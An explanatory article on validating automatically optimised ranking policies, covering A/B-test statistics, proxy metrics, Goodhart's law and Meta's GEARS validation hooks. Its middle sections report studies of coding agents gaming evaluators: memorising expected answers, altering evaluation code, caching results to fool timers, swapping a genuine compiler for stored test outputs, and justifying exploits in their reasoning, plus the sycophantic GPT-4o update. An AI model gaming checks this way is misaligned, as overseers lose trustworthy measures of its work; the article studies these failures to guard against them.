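# Statistical checks on automatically optimised ranking policies before and after deployment

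## Ranking policies, the metrics that judge them, and automated search

A ranking policy is a rule that decides which items each user of an online service sees and in what order. Social feeds, video sites and search engines all use ranking policies, and their operators change them continually. Engineers used to think up most of the changes, but software now proposes and tests many of them and keeps the ones that score best in short experiments. These experiments are noisy, and the scores stand in for something harder to measure, so the top-scoring policy is not always a better one. Companies therefore run statistical checks on a proposed policy before they release it, and some keep measuring afterwards.

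### A policy as a weighted sum

A typical feed ranks by prediction. When a user opens the app, the system gathers a few hundred posts, and a model estimates for each one the chance that this user will click it, watch it through or share it. The policy multiplies each estimate by a weight, adds the products and sorts the posts by the total:

$$\text{score} = w_{\text{click}}\,p_{\text{click}} + w_{\text{watch}}\,p_{\text{watch}} + w_{\text{share}}\,p_{\text{share}}$$

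Take two posts, with a weight of 1 on clicks and 2 on watches, and try two different weights on shares:

| | Click | Watch | Share | Score, share weight 10 | Score, share weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Post B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.46 |

Raising the share weight in the formula from the lower value to the higher one moves post B ahead of post A to the top of the feed, even though the predictions stay the same.

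*Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that Instagram Feed works this way. Because the scoring rule is a formula rather than a learned model, Meta's engineers can deploy or withdraw a new term within hours. LinkedIn's feed combines the predicted chance of a "long dwell" (staying on a post beyond a set time) with that of a like, comment or share, according to *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026). A candidate is a ranking policy or model change that the search has proposed but that is not yet in use, such as a new weight, an extra term, or a different model behind the predictions.

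### A/B tests, lift and uncertainty

Companies compare a candidate policy with the current one by running an A/B test. The platform shows one randomly chosen group of users the candidate (the treatment) and another the current policy (the control). *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* (Kohavi, Tang and colleagues, 2020) reports that Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft ran over 20,000 experiments a year, commonly with more than a million users in each. About two-thirds of promising ideas failed to improve the metric they targeted, and in search engines the failure rate was 80 to 90%.

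Analysts want to know the average treatment effect, which is how much a metric would change, on average, if everyone got the candidate policy instead of the current one. They can't observe it directly because each user sees only one version, as *Leveraging covariate adjustments at scale in online A/B testing* (2023) points out. They estimate it by subtracting the control group's average from the treatment group's. Dividing the difference by the control average gives the lift, the relative change in the metric.

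A second random draw of users would give a somewhat different lift, since chance puts a few more active people in one group or the other. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For a difference between two averages it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2}{n_1} + \frac{s_0^2}{n_0}}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the standard deviations of the metric across users in the treatment and control groups, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of users. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. Over many experiments, about 95% of intervals built like this contain the true effect. A lift counts as statistically significant when its interval excludes zero.

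*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a change of training algorithm at YouTube raised a site-wide metric by 0.06%, with an interval from 0.03% to 0.09%. The standard error is therefore about 0.015 percentage points, which puts the estimate four standard errors from zero. For a metric whose standard deviation equals its average, this precision requires roughly 89 million users in each group, assuming no variance reduction. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many users, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

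### Segments

An average effect can hide opposite reactions among different groups of users. A segment is a group of users defined by the value of a feature, such as the most active quarter. Analysts estimate the effect in a segment by comparing the treatment and control users within it. This estimate is less precise than the overall one, with a standard error about twice as large for a segment containing a quarter of the users.

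If segments react differently, a policy can give them different treatments. Yun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding ML Decision*, a paper on Meta's GEARS system for choosing among ranking policies, write such a policy as a list of pairs, each joining a segment to a treatment:

$$\mathcal{P} = \{(S_1, a_1), \ldots, (S_B, a_B)\}$$

In their case study, each of two treatments improved one metric and worsened the other, so neither was attractive for everyone. The first treatment lowered the first metric by 0.049% and raised the second by 0.282%, while the second treatment raised the first metric by 0.036% and lowered the second by 0.289%. Very active users gained more from one treatment and less active users from the other. The best policy that assigned treatments by segment raised the second metric by an estimated 0.350%, with no detectable change in the first.

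The number of possible policies grows quickly. If one feature splits users into four segments, and each segment can get any of four treatments or keep the current policy, there are 5⁴ = 625 policies. Doing this separately for each of a hundred features gives 62,500. Software can score all of them from a single randomised experiment, since every segment contains users on every treatment, but the best policy is then chosen from thousands of noisy estimates based on the same data.

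### Proxy, north-star and guardrail metrics

A company's goal for a feed usually takes a long time to measure, such as whether people still find it worth opening next year. The north-star metric is the slower measure closest to that goal, such as long-term return visits. A proxy metric, such as clicks in the first week, is quick to measure and stands in for the goal.

Firms use proxies because long-term outcomes take weeks or months to measure, and teams want to test new ideas sooner. *PROXIMA* (2026) lists click-through rate and session count among the usual proxies and describes one way they can fail unnoticed. A proxy may move with the long-term outcome across the whole population but against it in some segments. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in pooled data reverses within subgroups.

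Even when a team waits for the north-star metric, it can be hard to measure reliably. *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) compared 70 metrics in one platform's archive of experiments, where the north star was profit over the experiment and the four weeks after it. This was the least reliably measured of the 70. The paper attributes this to companies choosing slow, consequential outcomes as north stars, which short experiments measure poorly. It does not claim that every platform's north star is as unreliable, but the reasoning applies widely. An automated search can therefore use either a quick metric that differs slightly from the goal or a noisy measure of the goal itself.

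A guardrail metric is one that a candidate need not improve but may not harm beyond a stated limit. Loading time and crash rate are common examples. Zhang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *AutoLR*, an account of automated search at the Chinese games company NetEase, state the condition for each guardrail $k$ as

$$q_k\,\bigl(m_k^{\text{new}} - m_k^{\text{current}}\bigr) \ge -\epsilon_k$$

Here $m_k$ is the value of the metric, $q_k$ is +1 if higher is better and −1 if lower is better, and $\epsilon_k$ is the largest harm the engineers will accept. A candidate that fails the condition is rejected, no matter how much it improves other metrics.

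These names describe roles, and one quantity can play different roles for different changes. Meta approved one group of ranking terms on Instagram because they raised the time people spent in the feed. It approved another term, which predicts whether a user will ask for more posts like a recommended one, even though it cut time in the feed by 0.118%. Chen and colleagues report that each term had to succeed on the metric it was built to move, and that reviewers also looked at the full panel of metrics and the guardrails.

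### The search loop

Automated search repeats four steps. A program proposes candidates, which may be sets of weights, assignments of treatments to segments, or edits to the ranking model's code. It scores each one on recorded data or experimental results. It then selects among them by discarding those that breach a guardrail and ranking the rest. Finally, it promotes the best to the next stage, which may be a recommendation to engineers, a new baseline for later rounds, a live experiment or full release. The program records the results and uses them to shape its next proposals.

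NetEase's system trains each changed model, tests it on recorded data and combines click and watch-time measures into one score. A candidate that beats the current baseline by a set threshold becomes the new baseline. The system shelves smaller improvements for possible later use and discards the rest. Over 1,586 completed evaluations, it adopted about 4% of the candidates for one feed and 5% for the other. Engineers then decided which packages went to live A/B tests, and nine launch reviews recorded gains in those tests. Adoption has a lasting effect even before any user sees the result, because every later candidate is compared with the adopted one's score, including any part of that score due to luck.

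In live experiments at the short-video company Kuaishou, *AgentX* (2026) marks a candidate as worth keeping only if the main effect is statistically significant and above a minimum size, and the guardrails show no unacceptable damage to other parts of the business.

### From parameter tuning to agents that write code

Automated search for better rankers long predates language models. Tuning tools such as Google Vizier look for good numerical settings within ranges that engineers fix in advance. Many use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next setting to try. Instagram tunes the weights of its feed formula this way, using live experiments. Multi-armed bandits divide traffic among several variants and shift it towards the better ones as data arrives, while still occasionally trying the others. Neural architecture search automated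 the choice of a model's structure as well as its numerical settings, but it too could only combine components that people had specified.

Language-model agents read the production code, propose their own changes with reasons, and implement them. At YouTube, an agent replaced part of the ranking network with its own design. It also rewrote the reward, the formula that defines what the ranking model is trained to maximise, which a tuning tool with a fixed list of settings could not have done.

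Automated search has also sped up experimentation. Meta (2026), which introduced an agent for its advertising models, estimated that one manual cycle, from hypothesis to analysed result, takes days to weeks. Wang and colleagues report that YouTube's agents run about 100 experiments a week and people run 1 to 10, though both figures are only orders of magnitude. The agents' experiments took no engineering hours, and the language model cost about $20,000 over six months. Ideas now take little effort to produce, but testing them live takes as much traffic and waiting time as before.

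### How a selected policy can disappoint

A measured gain can be noise, since a candidate that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better at the 95% level. A team that tests ten useless candidates a week will see about one false winner a month, and agents that test a hundred a week will produce about ten a month. Checking many metrics also produces false positives. Chen and colleagues' six experiments on Instagram gave 270 comparisons, of which about fourteen would look significant by chance alone, so they decided beforehand which metrics would count for each change. Even a candidate with a real effect tends to look better than it is, because a search selects the highest estimates, and these are often high partly by luck. Statisticians call this overstatement the winner's curse. Kohavi and colleagues describe search teams that rerun every positive result and take credit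 only for the second measurement, which selection has not inflated.

A real gain can also be temporary. Instagram launched one term in its ranking formula after it increased sessions by 0.066%, a gain that a second experiment confirmed, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Eight weeks later, the term increased sessions by only 0.009%, with a margin of error of about 0.02 percentage points either way, which excludes the original figure. The term still increased the time people spent in the feed, but it no longer made them come back more often. Chen and colleagues attribute the loss to continuous retuning of the other weights in the formula while the term stayed the same. A policy is brittle if its measured gain disappears with time, new users or small changes in conditions, and an experiment that lasts a week or two provides little evidence of whether this will happen.

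In other cases the metric rises without the improvement it is meant to measure. A bug in an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gave users very poor results. Kohavi and colleagues (2012) report in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and that revenue also rose. People search again when they do not find an answer. Microsoft tracked its progress by revenue and its share of searches, so the bug was a success by those measures. The rise in queries was real, so a second experiment with more users would only have confirmed it.

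## How optimisers find solutions that raise the metric but not its purpose

The Bing bug really did raise queries and revenue, but for the wrong reason, and an automated search that scored candidates on those metrics would have promoted it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it for control. Goodhart's law now refers to any case in which optimising a metric weakens its link to the goal behind it. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four causes: selection on noise, extreme values, broken causal links and adversarial responses. These often occur together but need different remedies. For example, more data reduces noise but doesn't fix a metric that measures the wrong thing.

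### Selection on noise

Suppose that a candidate's measured score $M$ is its true value $G$ plus a random error:

$$M = G + \varepsilon$$

Picking the candidate with the highest metric score $M$ favours a large positive error $\varepsilon$ as well as a high true value $G$. This produces the winner's curse, even if the errors average zero across all candidates. The size of the effect depends partly on how many candidates the search compared. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the effect unavoidable because no metric is exact.

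In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) let language-model agents rewrite the training code of a model that finds similar books for Amazon's recommendations. They scored each version by how often a customer's next purchase was among the six books the model placed closest to an earlier purchase. The hand-tuned model scored 3.79%. The agents' best version scored 6.90% on its best test date, or 1.82 times as much, and averaged 6.18% over 11 dates, or 1.63 times the hand-tuned score. About three-quarters of the improvement on the best date remained in the average, and the rest came from choosing that date.

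The harm from noise depends on how often large errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the equation above for different kinds of error. When errors are normally distributed, Goodhart's law is weak, meaning that candidates with higher scores still have higher true values on average, though the scores overstate them. But if very large errors are more common than equally large true improvements, those errors produce most of the highest scores, and among the top candidates a higher score goes with a lower true value. Total viewing time could behave this way if a few devices left playing overnight outweighed thousands of ordinary users.

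### Extreme values

A relationship that holds in ordinary conditions can fail at the extremes. In an invented example, a feed gives sensational items a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. Compared with zero weight, this changes first-week clicks by $10w$ per cent and return visits over 90 days by $2w - 6w^2$ per cent. A little sensation makes the feed livelier, and people come back slightly more often, but when $w$ exceeds 1/3 it drives enough people away that return visits fall below their level at zero weight.

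| Weight $w$ | First-week clicks | 90-day return visits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | +1.0% | +0.14% |
| 1/6 | +1.7% | +0.17% |
| 1/3 | +3.3% | 0 |
| 0.50 | +5.0% | −0.50% |
| 1 | +10.0% | −4.0% |

Return visits peak at $w = 1/6$, where their derivative, $2 - 12w$, equals zero. Clicks keep rising beyond that point, so a search that maximises clicks chooses $w = 1$, and the company loses 4% of its return visits.

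Past experiments might have given little warning. If engineers had tried only evenly spaced weights between 0 and 0.1, the correlation between clicks and return visits across those experiments would have been 0.99. A straight line fitted to the results would have predicted a rise in return visits of about 1.4% at $w = 1$. Clicks would have been an excellent proxy within that range, but it covers only a tenth of the possible weights.

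This is also why a stronger optimiser makes a fixed metric less reliable. A tuning tool confined to weights below 0.1 improves both clicks and return visits. If the tool can go up to 0.5, it gains five times as many clicks but reduces return visits, and with no limit it reduces them by eight times as much as it did at 0.5. Only the range of allowed weights differs between these cases. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how much optimisation power someone directs at the proxy.

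*Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of decision-making agents, compares the difference between noise and extreme values to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Statisticians can estimate how much of a gain is noise and discount it. An extreme value can make behaviour change suddenly as the search gets stronger, and that change is harder to predict from earlier results.

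### Broken causal links

Two quantities can rise and fall together without either causing the other. Suppose the people who comment most on a service also return most, because they are strongly interested in its subject. A policy that fills the feed with posts that provoke comments will raise comments without increasing that interest. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained against a learned score, describes a similar possibility. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are long. If the learned score gives credit for length, training will produce longer answers that are no better.

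At Bing, the bug broke the link between searching more and being well served. In their 2012 paper, Kohavi and colleagues explain the result by splitting the number of queries into three factors:

$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}} = \frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

A session is a period of activity that ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. Satisfied users come back more often, which raises sessions per user. The bug, which made search results worse, raised queries per session instead. Revenue per user rose by more than 30% because the advertisements seemed more relevant beside the poor results and drew more clicks.

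Kohavi and colleagues compare this to raising prices in a shop, where revenue rises at first but customers gradually leave. They recommend sessions per user as the key metric for search experiments. They think queries per session should fall, but only if users are completing their tasks. That metric is hard to interpret on its own because a fall can also mean that users have given up.

### Adversarial responses

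A metric can also fail because people respond to it. If video creators learn that a feed gives comments a high weight, some will ask viewers to comment, or make deliberate mistakes for viewers to correct. Comments then become a worse guide to satisfaction than they were when the engineers chose the weight. An A/B test can easily miss this because creators have little reason to adapt to a policy that affects 1% of their audience, so many will adapt only after full release.

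Incentives can create the same problem inside a company. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the cobra effect, after a possibly apocryphal story in which the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, a language-model agent that a company instructs to improve a score may do so in a way that the engineers never considered.

### The GPT-4o update

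OpenAI tests new versions of its chat models much as a platform tests a ranking policy. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, passed these tests but made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

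Before release, the offline evaluations generally looked good. The small A/B tests, which draw on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, suggested that people liked the new version. None of the release evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI overruled them because of the positive results from users, and later called that decision wrong.

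The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a weak check partly because it used one of the same measures as the training. A model trained to earn approval should do well on a test of approval, whether or not its answers are better for the user. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs ratings, so it is uncertain how much they contributed.

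### Agents that exploit their evaluators

A language-model agent that writes code has more ways to raise a score than a program that only adjusts weights. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a real product that checks people's recitation of the Quran from memory. The agents had to write a program that finds the verses in an error-prone speech transcript and splits it by verse. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each made three attempts, each limited to one hour or 30 experiments. The agents could not edit the scoring script, but every experiment used the same 258 recordings, and the failure reports included the expected answers.

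The score added up three kinds of error, so lower was better, and a program that did nothing scored 2.0. Claude Code averaged 0.078 and Codex 0.007. Codex's lead came largely from memorisation. Its three final programs contained 39, 19 and 41 verse numbers, most of them answers to particular recordings, while Claude Code's contained none. The official answers scored about 0.008 instead of zero because the labels for two recordings were inconsistent, and two of the Codex programs scored better than that.

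Askarbekuly and colleagues then repeated the study, but held out some data, told both agents about it, removed the expected answers from the failure reports, and stopped separate attempts from sharing files. The memorisation disappeared, and so did Codex's lead on the recordings the agents could see. On the held-out recordings, however, Codex made fewer errors in finding and splitting verses, with a score of 0.085 against the other agent's 0.121. Codex's programs in the first study had combined a good general method with a list of stored answers. The study cannot show which of the four changes stopped the memorisation, and three attempts per agent are too few to draw conclusions about either product.

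An agent can also exploit a metric without access to any answers. In a second system at Amazon, an agent adjusted a model that sorts books into nested clusters. Its main metric was coherence, which measures how similar the books in each cluster are. The agent raised coherence by making the clusters finer, until many of the deeper ones held a single book and were useless for browsing. Chandran and colleagues had made the evaluator read-only, which they considered a protection against gaming, but the definition of coherence allowed the agent to raise the score without altering the evaluator. The engineers had to restrict the number of levels and add a separate measure of whether the clusters were usable.

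Some agents try to change the evaluation. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) tested two agents on three machine-learning tasks, running each agent 40 times per task. The agents tried to alter the evaluation in half of the runs. Where they could alter it, reported scores often exceeded the true ones. Locking the evaluator reduced this inflation to about zero.

Other agents exploit how the evaluator works without changing its code. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that run on graphics processors (GPUs), reports that some agents calculated a result during the correctness check, saved it, and returned the saved copy while the timer was running. Others moved the calculation to a part of the processor that the timer did not cover.

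Longer searches give agents more chances to find such tricks. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents tried to speed up small GPU programs. The agents saw only how fast each program ran by itself, and the researchers then measured its speed as part of a full training job. In 73.8% of cases the program became faster by itself but did not speed up the full job. The share of tasks with an apparent improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps of search and by 57.8 points after 100. Zhao and colleagues count all of these cases as reward hacking, their term for gaming. The actual rate of gaming is probably lower, since some agents may have made a real improvement to a part that did not speed up the whole.

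A search can replace a genuine solution with an exploit. In the main SpecBench experiments, agents built software against visible tests, and hidden tests checked whether the same features worked in combination. On one task, an agent wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same search, the agent replaced it with a table of stored outputs for the visible test programs. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search selected it because it had the higher score.

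Evolutionary searches build new candidates from the best existing ones. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single exploit with an inflated score can become the parent of most later candidates and spread through the search.

### Why companies still use proxies

Most gains on a proxy metric do not come from gaming it. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 language models tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Exploit rates ranged from 0 to 13.9%, so even the worst model usually did the work. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language-model evaluation, argues that such rates depend on the task and the surrounding software and that researchers should not pool them, so these figures do not give a general rate for agents in other settings.

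Microsoft has also found valuable changes using the metrics that misled it in one experiment. Kohavi's textbook *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, which shares its main title with the 2012 paper, describes a test of a new layout for ad titles on Bing. Within hours, the test set off an alert for suspiciously high revenue. Such alerts usually indicate a serious bug, such as double billing, but this time revenue had really risen by 12%, then worth more than $100 million a year in the United States, without significant harm to the main measures of user experience. Microsoft repeated the experiment several times over a long period.

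The recitation agents also produced something useful by optimising a score. The best program from the second study made about a tenth as many errors on held-out recordings as the pipeline engineers had built by hand, and it now runs in the product.

Relying on slow metrics alone would greatly slow development. A team that waits 90 days for return visits can complete about four successive rounds of experiments a year, compared with 52 for a team that uses first-week clicks. The slow metric may also need many more users. At the best weight in the invented example, clicks rise by 1.67% and return visits by 0.167%. If both metrics vary equally among users relative to their averages, detecting the effect on return visits takes a hundred times as many users because it is a tenth as large. With the same number of users, the search would choose among estimates that are much noisier relative to the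 effects, so replacing the proxy would reduce the danger from broken causal links but increase the danger of selecting on noise.

Proxies are most reliable for small changes, within a range where someone has already compared them with the slower metric they stand in for. Surrogate methods, which estimate long-term effects from several short-term measures, can help but rely on their own assumptions.

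### Telling gaming from a trade-off

A policy that improves one metric and harms another may reflect a real trade-off between two worthwhile goals. For example, Instagram's reviewers accepted a term that predicted which recommendations people would ask to see more of, knowing that it reduced time in the feed. In gaming, by contrast, the metric rises but the thing it is supposed to measure does not.

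One way to tell a real improvement from an exploit is to close the suspected loophole and measure again. *EvalSafetyGap* asks researchers who report an exploit to state whether the behaviour persists afterwards. Codex's lead on the visible recordings vanished in the second study, as one would expect if it had come from stored answers. Thaman found that simple changes to the test environment cut exploits by 88% without lowering the models' success at the tasks, so the exploits had contributed little to that success. For a ranking policy, engineers can check a second measure of the same purpose that the search did not optimise, such as sessions per user when the search maximised queries. A real improvement in usefulness should appear in both measures.

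It also helps to find out how the candidate produced its gain. The stored verse numbers and the single-book clusters were obvious once people looked. *SOL-ExecBench* calculates the shortest time in which the hardware could run each program and flags any faster result for inspection. A faster result is not proof of gaming, because the calculation ignores legitimate shortcuts that depend on the data. Ranking policies have no comparable physical limit, so engineers can only judge whether a gain is implausibly large by comparing it with past experiments. This sometimes flags a real success, such as the 12% gain at Bing.

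The agent's intentions are a poor guide to whether its solution serves the metric's purpose. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most failures came from software whose parts worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, although the agent had not intended to deceive anyone. In 72% of the exploits that Thaman recorded, the model's written reasoning included an explicit justification, and models often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

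Asking agents to check themselves gives mixed results. Zhao and colleagues had agents review their own work for gaming whenever the visible score improved. The rate of apparent gaming fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on the GPU tasks but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of algorithm problems.

Repeated failure to improve competing metrics together can be evidence of a real trade-off. After Amazon's engineers restricted the clustering agent, it completed 15 runs and more than 150 experiments without meeting its three targets, which covered coherence, genre purity and typical cluster size. Chandran and colleagues concluded that the conflict was structural and better tuning would not remove it. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because every run used the same family of models and people had chosen the targets. The engineers eventually turned to a further processing step outside the model,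 so the conflict may lie in that kind of model rather than in the task of sorting books.

Whether a solution raises the metric but not its purpose sometimes depends on what the company wanted. In the invented example, gaining a further 1% of clicks lowers return visits by about 0.2% when $w$ is 1/3, and by about 1% when $w$ is close to 1. A company that earns money from each click might reasonably accept the smaller loss. But if a company tracks clicks only because they usually predict return visits, it has no reason to go beyond $w = 1/6$. An experiment would give identical results in both situations, so the company needs to record what a metric is for before the search begins.

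## The validation hooks in Meta's GEARS system

A search can promote a policy whose gain is noise or will soon fade, even when a company has recorded what each metric is for. Engineers can guard against this with a validation hook, a fixed, automatic check in code that can block a candidate policy from moving on. GEARS, the Meta system that assigns different treatments to different segments, has two hooks. One rejects policies that rely on unstable user features, and the other rejects policies whose gains are not statistically significant.

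GEARS uses the results of a randomised experiment. An engineer states a goal in plain language, such as keeping a gain in one metric without harming another. A program generates candidate policies, and a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the published tests) narrows them down by writing and running commands. The model also looks up what the user features mean and explains the trade-offs. The validation hooks run before GEARS adds any policy to its list of recommendations. Yun and colleagues report that a session costs about $3.75 and takes one to two days, where engineers used to need one to two weeks.

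### How GAS generates the candidates

GEARS gets its candidates from an older Meta platform, GAS (Generalized Auto Segmentation), which Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GAS*, designed to work across products and server systems. GAS splits users by the value of a single feature $X$, such as the number of posts they opened last week. Let $Q(X, p)$ be the value that separates the lowest fraction $p$ of users from the rest. A quantile split creates $N$ segments of equal size:

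$$S_i = \left\{u : Q\!\left(X, \tfrac{i-1}{N}\right) < X(u) \le Q\!\left(X, \tfrac{i}{N}\right)\right\}, \quad i = 1, \ldots, N$$

When $N$ is 4, these are the least active quarter, the next quarter, and so on. A binary split uses only one of the boundaries, numbered $i_0$, and so creates two segments:

$$S_1 = \left\{u : X(u) \le Q\!\left(X, \tfrac{i_0}{N}\right)\right\}, \qquad S_2 = \left\{u : X(u) > Q\!\left(X, \tfrac{i_0}{N}\right)\right\}$$

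With $N = 4$, the boundary can be the 25th, 50th or 75th percentile. Binary splits leave fewer policies to compare. If each group can get either of two treatments or the current policy, splitting a feature into quarters gives 3⁴ = 81 policies, while each binary split gives 3² = 9.

To choose among these policies, GAS gives each metric a weight, adds up the weighted lifts, and finds the treatment with the highest total in each segment. It then repeats this with other weights, which yields hundreds of candidate policies from one experiment. Weights that favour return visits, for example, may produce a different policy from weights that favour viewing time.

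### The tolerance-based Pareto filter

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto frontier, and choosing among them means giving up some of one metric to gain more of another. A search by weighted totals can miss part of this frontier, as three invented policies show:

| Policy | Lift in Metric 1 | Lift in Metric 2 |
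|---|---|---|
| A | +0.40% | 0 |
| B | 0 | +0.40% |
| C | +0.18% | +0.18% |

Neither A nor B dominates C. But if the weights add up to 1, C's weighted total is always 0.18, while the better of A and B always totals at least 0.20. C therefore never comes first, although a team that wants some of both metrics might prefer it. This is why GEARS keeps the best few policies for each set of weights. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, for example, C comes second.

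GEARS then removes dominated policies, with an allowance for measurement error. Let $\mu_m(p)$ be the estimated lift of policy $p$ on metric $m$, and $\sigma_m(p)$ its standard error. The allowance is

$$\epsilon_m(p) = \gamma\,\sigma_m(p)$$

where $\gamma$ is a number, zero or greater, that the engineers choose. According to the published pseudocode, GEARS discards $p$ if some other candidate $q$ meets two conditions:

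$$\mu_m(q) \ge \mu_m(p) - \epsilon_m(p) \ \text{ for every } m$$

$$\mu_m(q) > \mu_m(p) + \epsilon_m(p) \ \text{ for at least one } m$$

If $\gamma$ is zero, this is ordinary dominance. A larger $\gamma$ keeps policies that trail by less than the allowance. These near-best policies are worth keeping because a small difference between two estimates may be chance, and because the policy with the slightly lower estimate may use a more stable feature or be easier to explain. In the GEARS case study, the top three policies raised the second metric by 0.350%, 0.349% and 0.338%, each with an interval of ±0.092. Engineers would lose little by choosing the third if its feature were more reliable.

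The same rule can also discard a policy on the ordinary frontier. Suppose the allowance is 0.05 percentage points on both metrics. Policy $p$ has lifts of 0.30% and 0.10%, and policy $q$ has lifts of 0.28% and 0.20%. Neither dominates the other in the ordinary sense, because each is better on one metric. GEARS would discard $p$, because $q$ trails by only 0.02 points on the first metric and leads by 0.10 on the second. That seems reasonable, but Yun and colleagues describe a different rule in their main text. Under that rule, $p$ is discarded only if another policy beats it on every metric after the allowances, so $p$ would survive. They do not give the value of $\gamma$ they used, so it is unclear how strict the filter is in practice.

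### The two default hooks

The first hook checks the stability of every feature that a candidate uses. It calculates the user-cohort shift ratio, which is the share of users who end up in a different segment after six months:

$$\phi_{\text{shift}} = \frac{\text{users whose segment differs after six months}}{\text{all users compared}}$$

The limit is 15% for binary splits and 45% for quantile splits. If any feature in a policy exceeds its limit, the hook rejects the policy.

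The second hook requires the 95% confidence interval of the primary metric to exclude zero. It sets no minimum gain, so a very small gain can pass in an experiment with half a billion users. It also does not account for the role of luck in picking the best of hundreds of candidates.

An earlier Meta system had a partial safeguard against this. *Interpretable Personalized Experimentation* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2021) describes a decision tree that finds segments in one part of the data and estimates the treatment effects in another. A segment that stood out by chance in the first part should look ordinary in the second. The system also removed segments with too few treatment or control users. Yun and colleagues mention no such division of the data. The division matters less for GAS in one respect, because its boundaries are fixed percentiles that the search cannot move to fit noise. But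 the search chooses the feature and the treatments by looking at the results, and those choices can fit noise too.

Both hooks are ordinary code, so they return the same result for the same data. GEARS logs each result, so engineers can later see why it rejected a policy.

### The stability benchmark

To set the limits, Meta's engineers first measured a group of features that they already considered stable. They used two kinds of split, one into four equal quarters and one into two segments at the 25th or 75th percentile. They then measured other features over the same six-month window:

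| Feature | Shift, four quarters | Shift, two segments | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline set | 6% | 2% | Benchmark |
| Feature 2 (product) | 16% | 4% | Stable |
| Feature 3 (engagement) | 30% | 10–12% | Stable with two segments |
| Feature 4 (product) | about 50% | about 20% | Unstable |
| Feature 5 (product) | not given | about 30% | Unstable |

Some users moved between segments even with the baseline features. Splitting a feature into four segments caused more movement than splitting it into two, because users had three boundaries to cross instead of one. Binary splits are therefore attractive for features that fluctuate.

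Each limit is exactly 7.5 times the baseline figure for its kind of split, but Yun and colleagues do not explain why that much movement is acceptable. It is also unclear why they call Feature 3 stable only with two segments, since its 30% shift with four is well within the 45% limit.

If a user's value in six months were unrelated to today's value, 75% of users would change quartile. With a single boundary at the 25th percentile, 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% would change segment. The quantile limit allows 60% of the movement expected by chance, and the binary limit allows 40%. Feature 5, at about 30%, is not far from the 37.5% expected by chance.

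Yun and colleagues describe the check both as a filter on which features may enter the search and as a hook that runs before promotion. Filtering out an unstable feature before the search reduces the number of competing policies, and so the chance that one wins by luck. If the hook catches the feature just before promotion, the engineers get a log of the rejected policies, but those policies have already competed with the others for places on the shortlist.

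### Why migration between segments matters

An invented example shows how movement between segments can use up a gain. Suppose that a policy gives each of two segments the treatment that suits it. A user who receives the right treatment gains $g$, and a user who receives the wrong one loses $g$. Suppose also that the platform assigns treatments once and never updates them. These assumptions are for illustration and do not come from Yun and colleagues. If everyone starts with the right treatment and a share $s$ of users then moves to the other segment, the average gain becomes

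$$(1-s)\,g - s\,g = g\,(1-2s)$$

| Share of users who moved | Share of the gain left |
|---|---|
| 2% | 96% |
| 8% | 84% |
| 15% | 70% |
| 20% | 60% |
| 45% | 10% |
| 50% | 0 |

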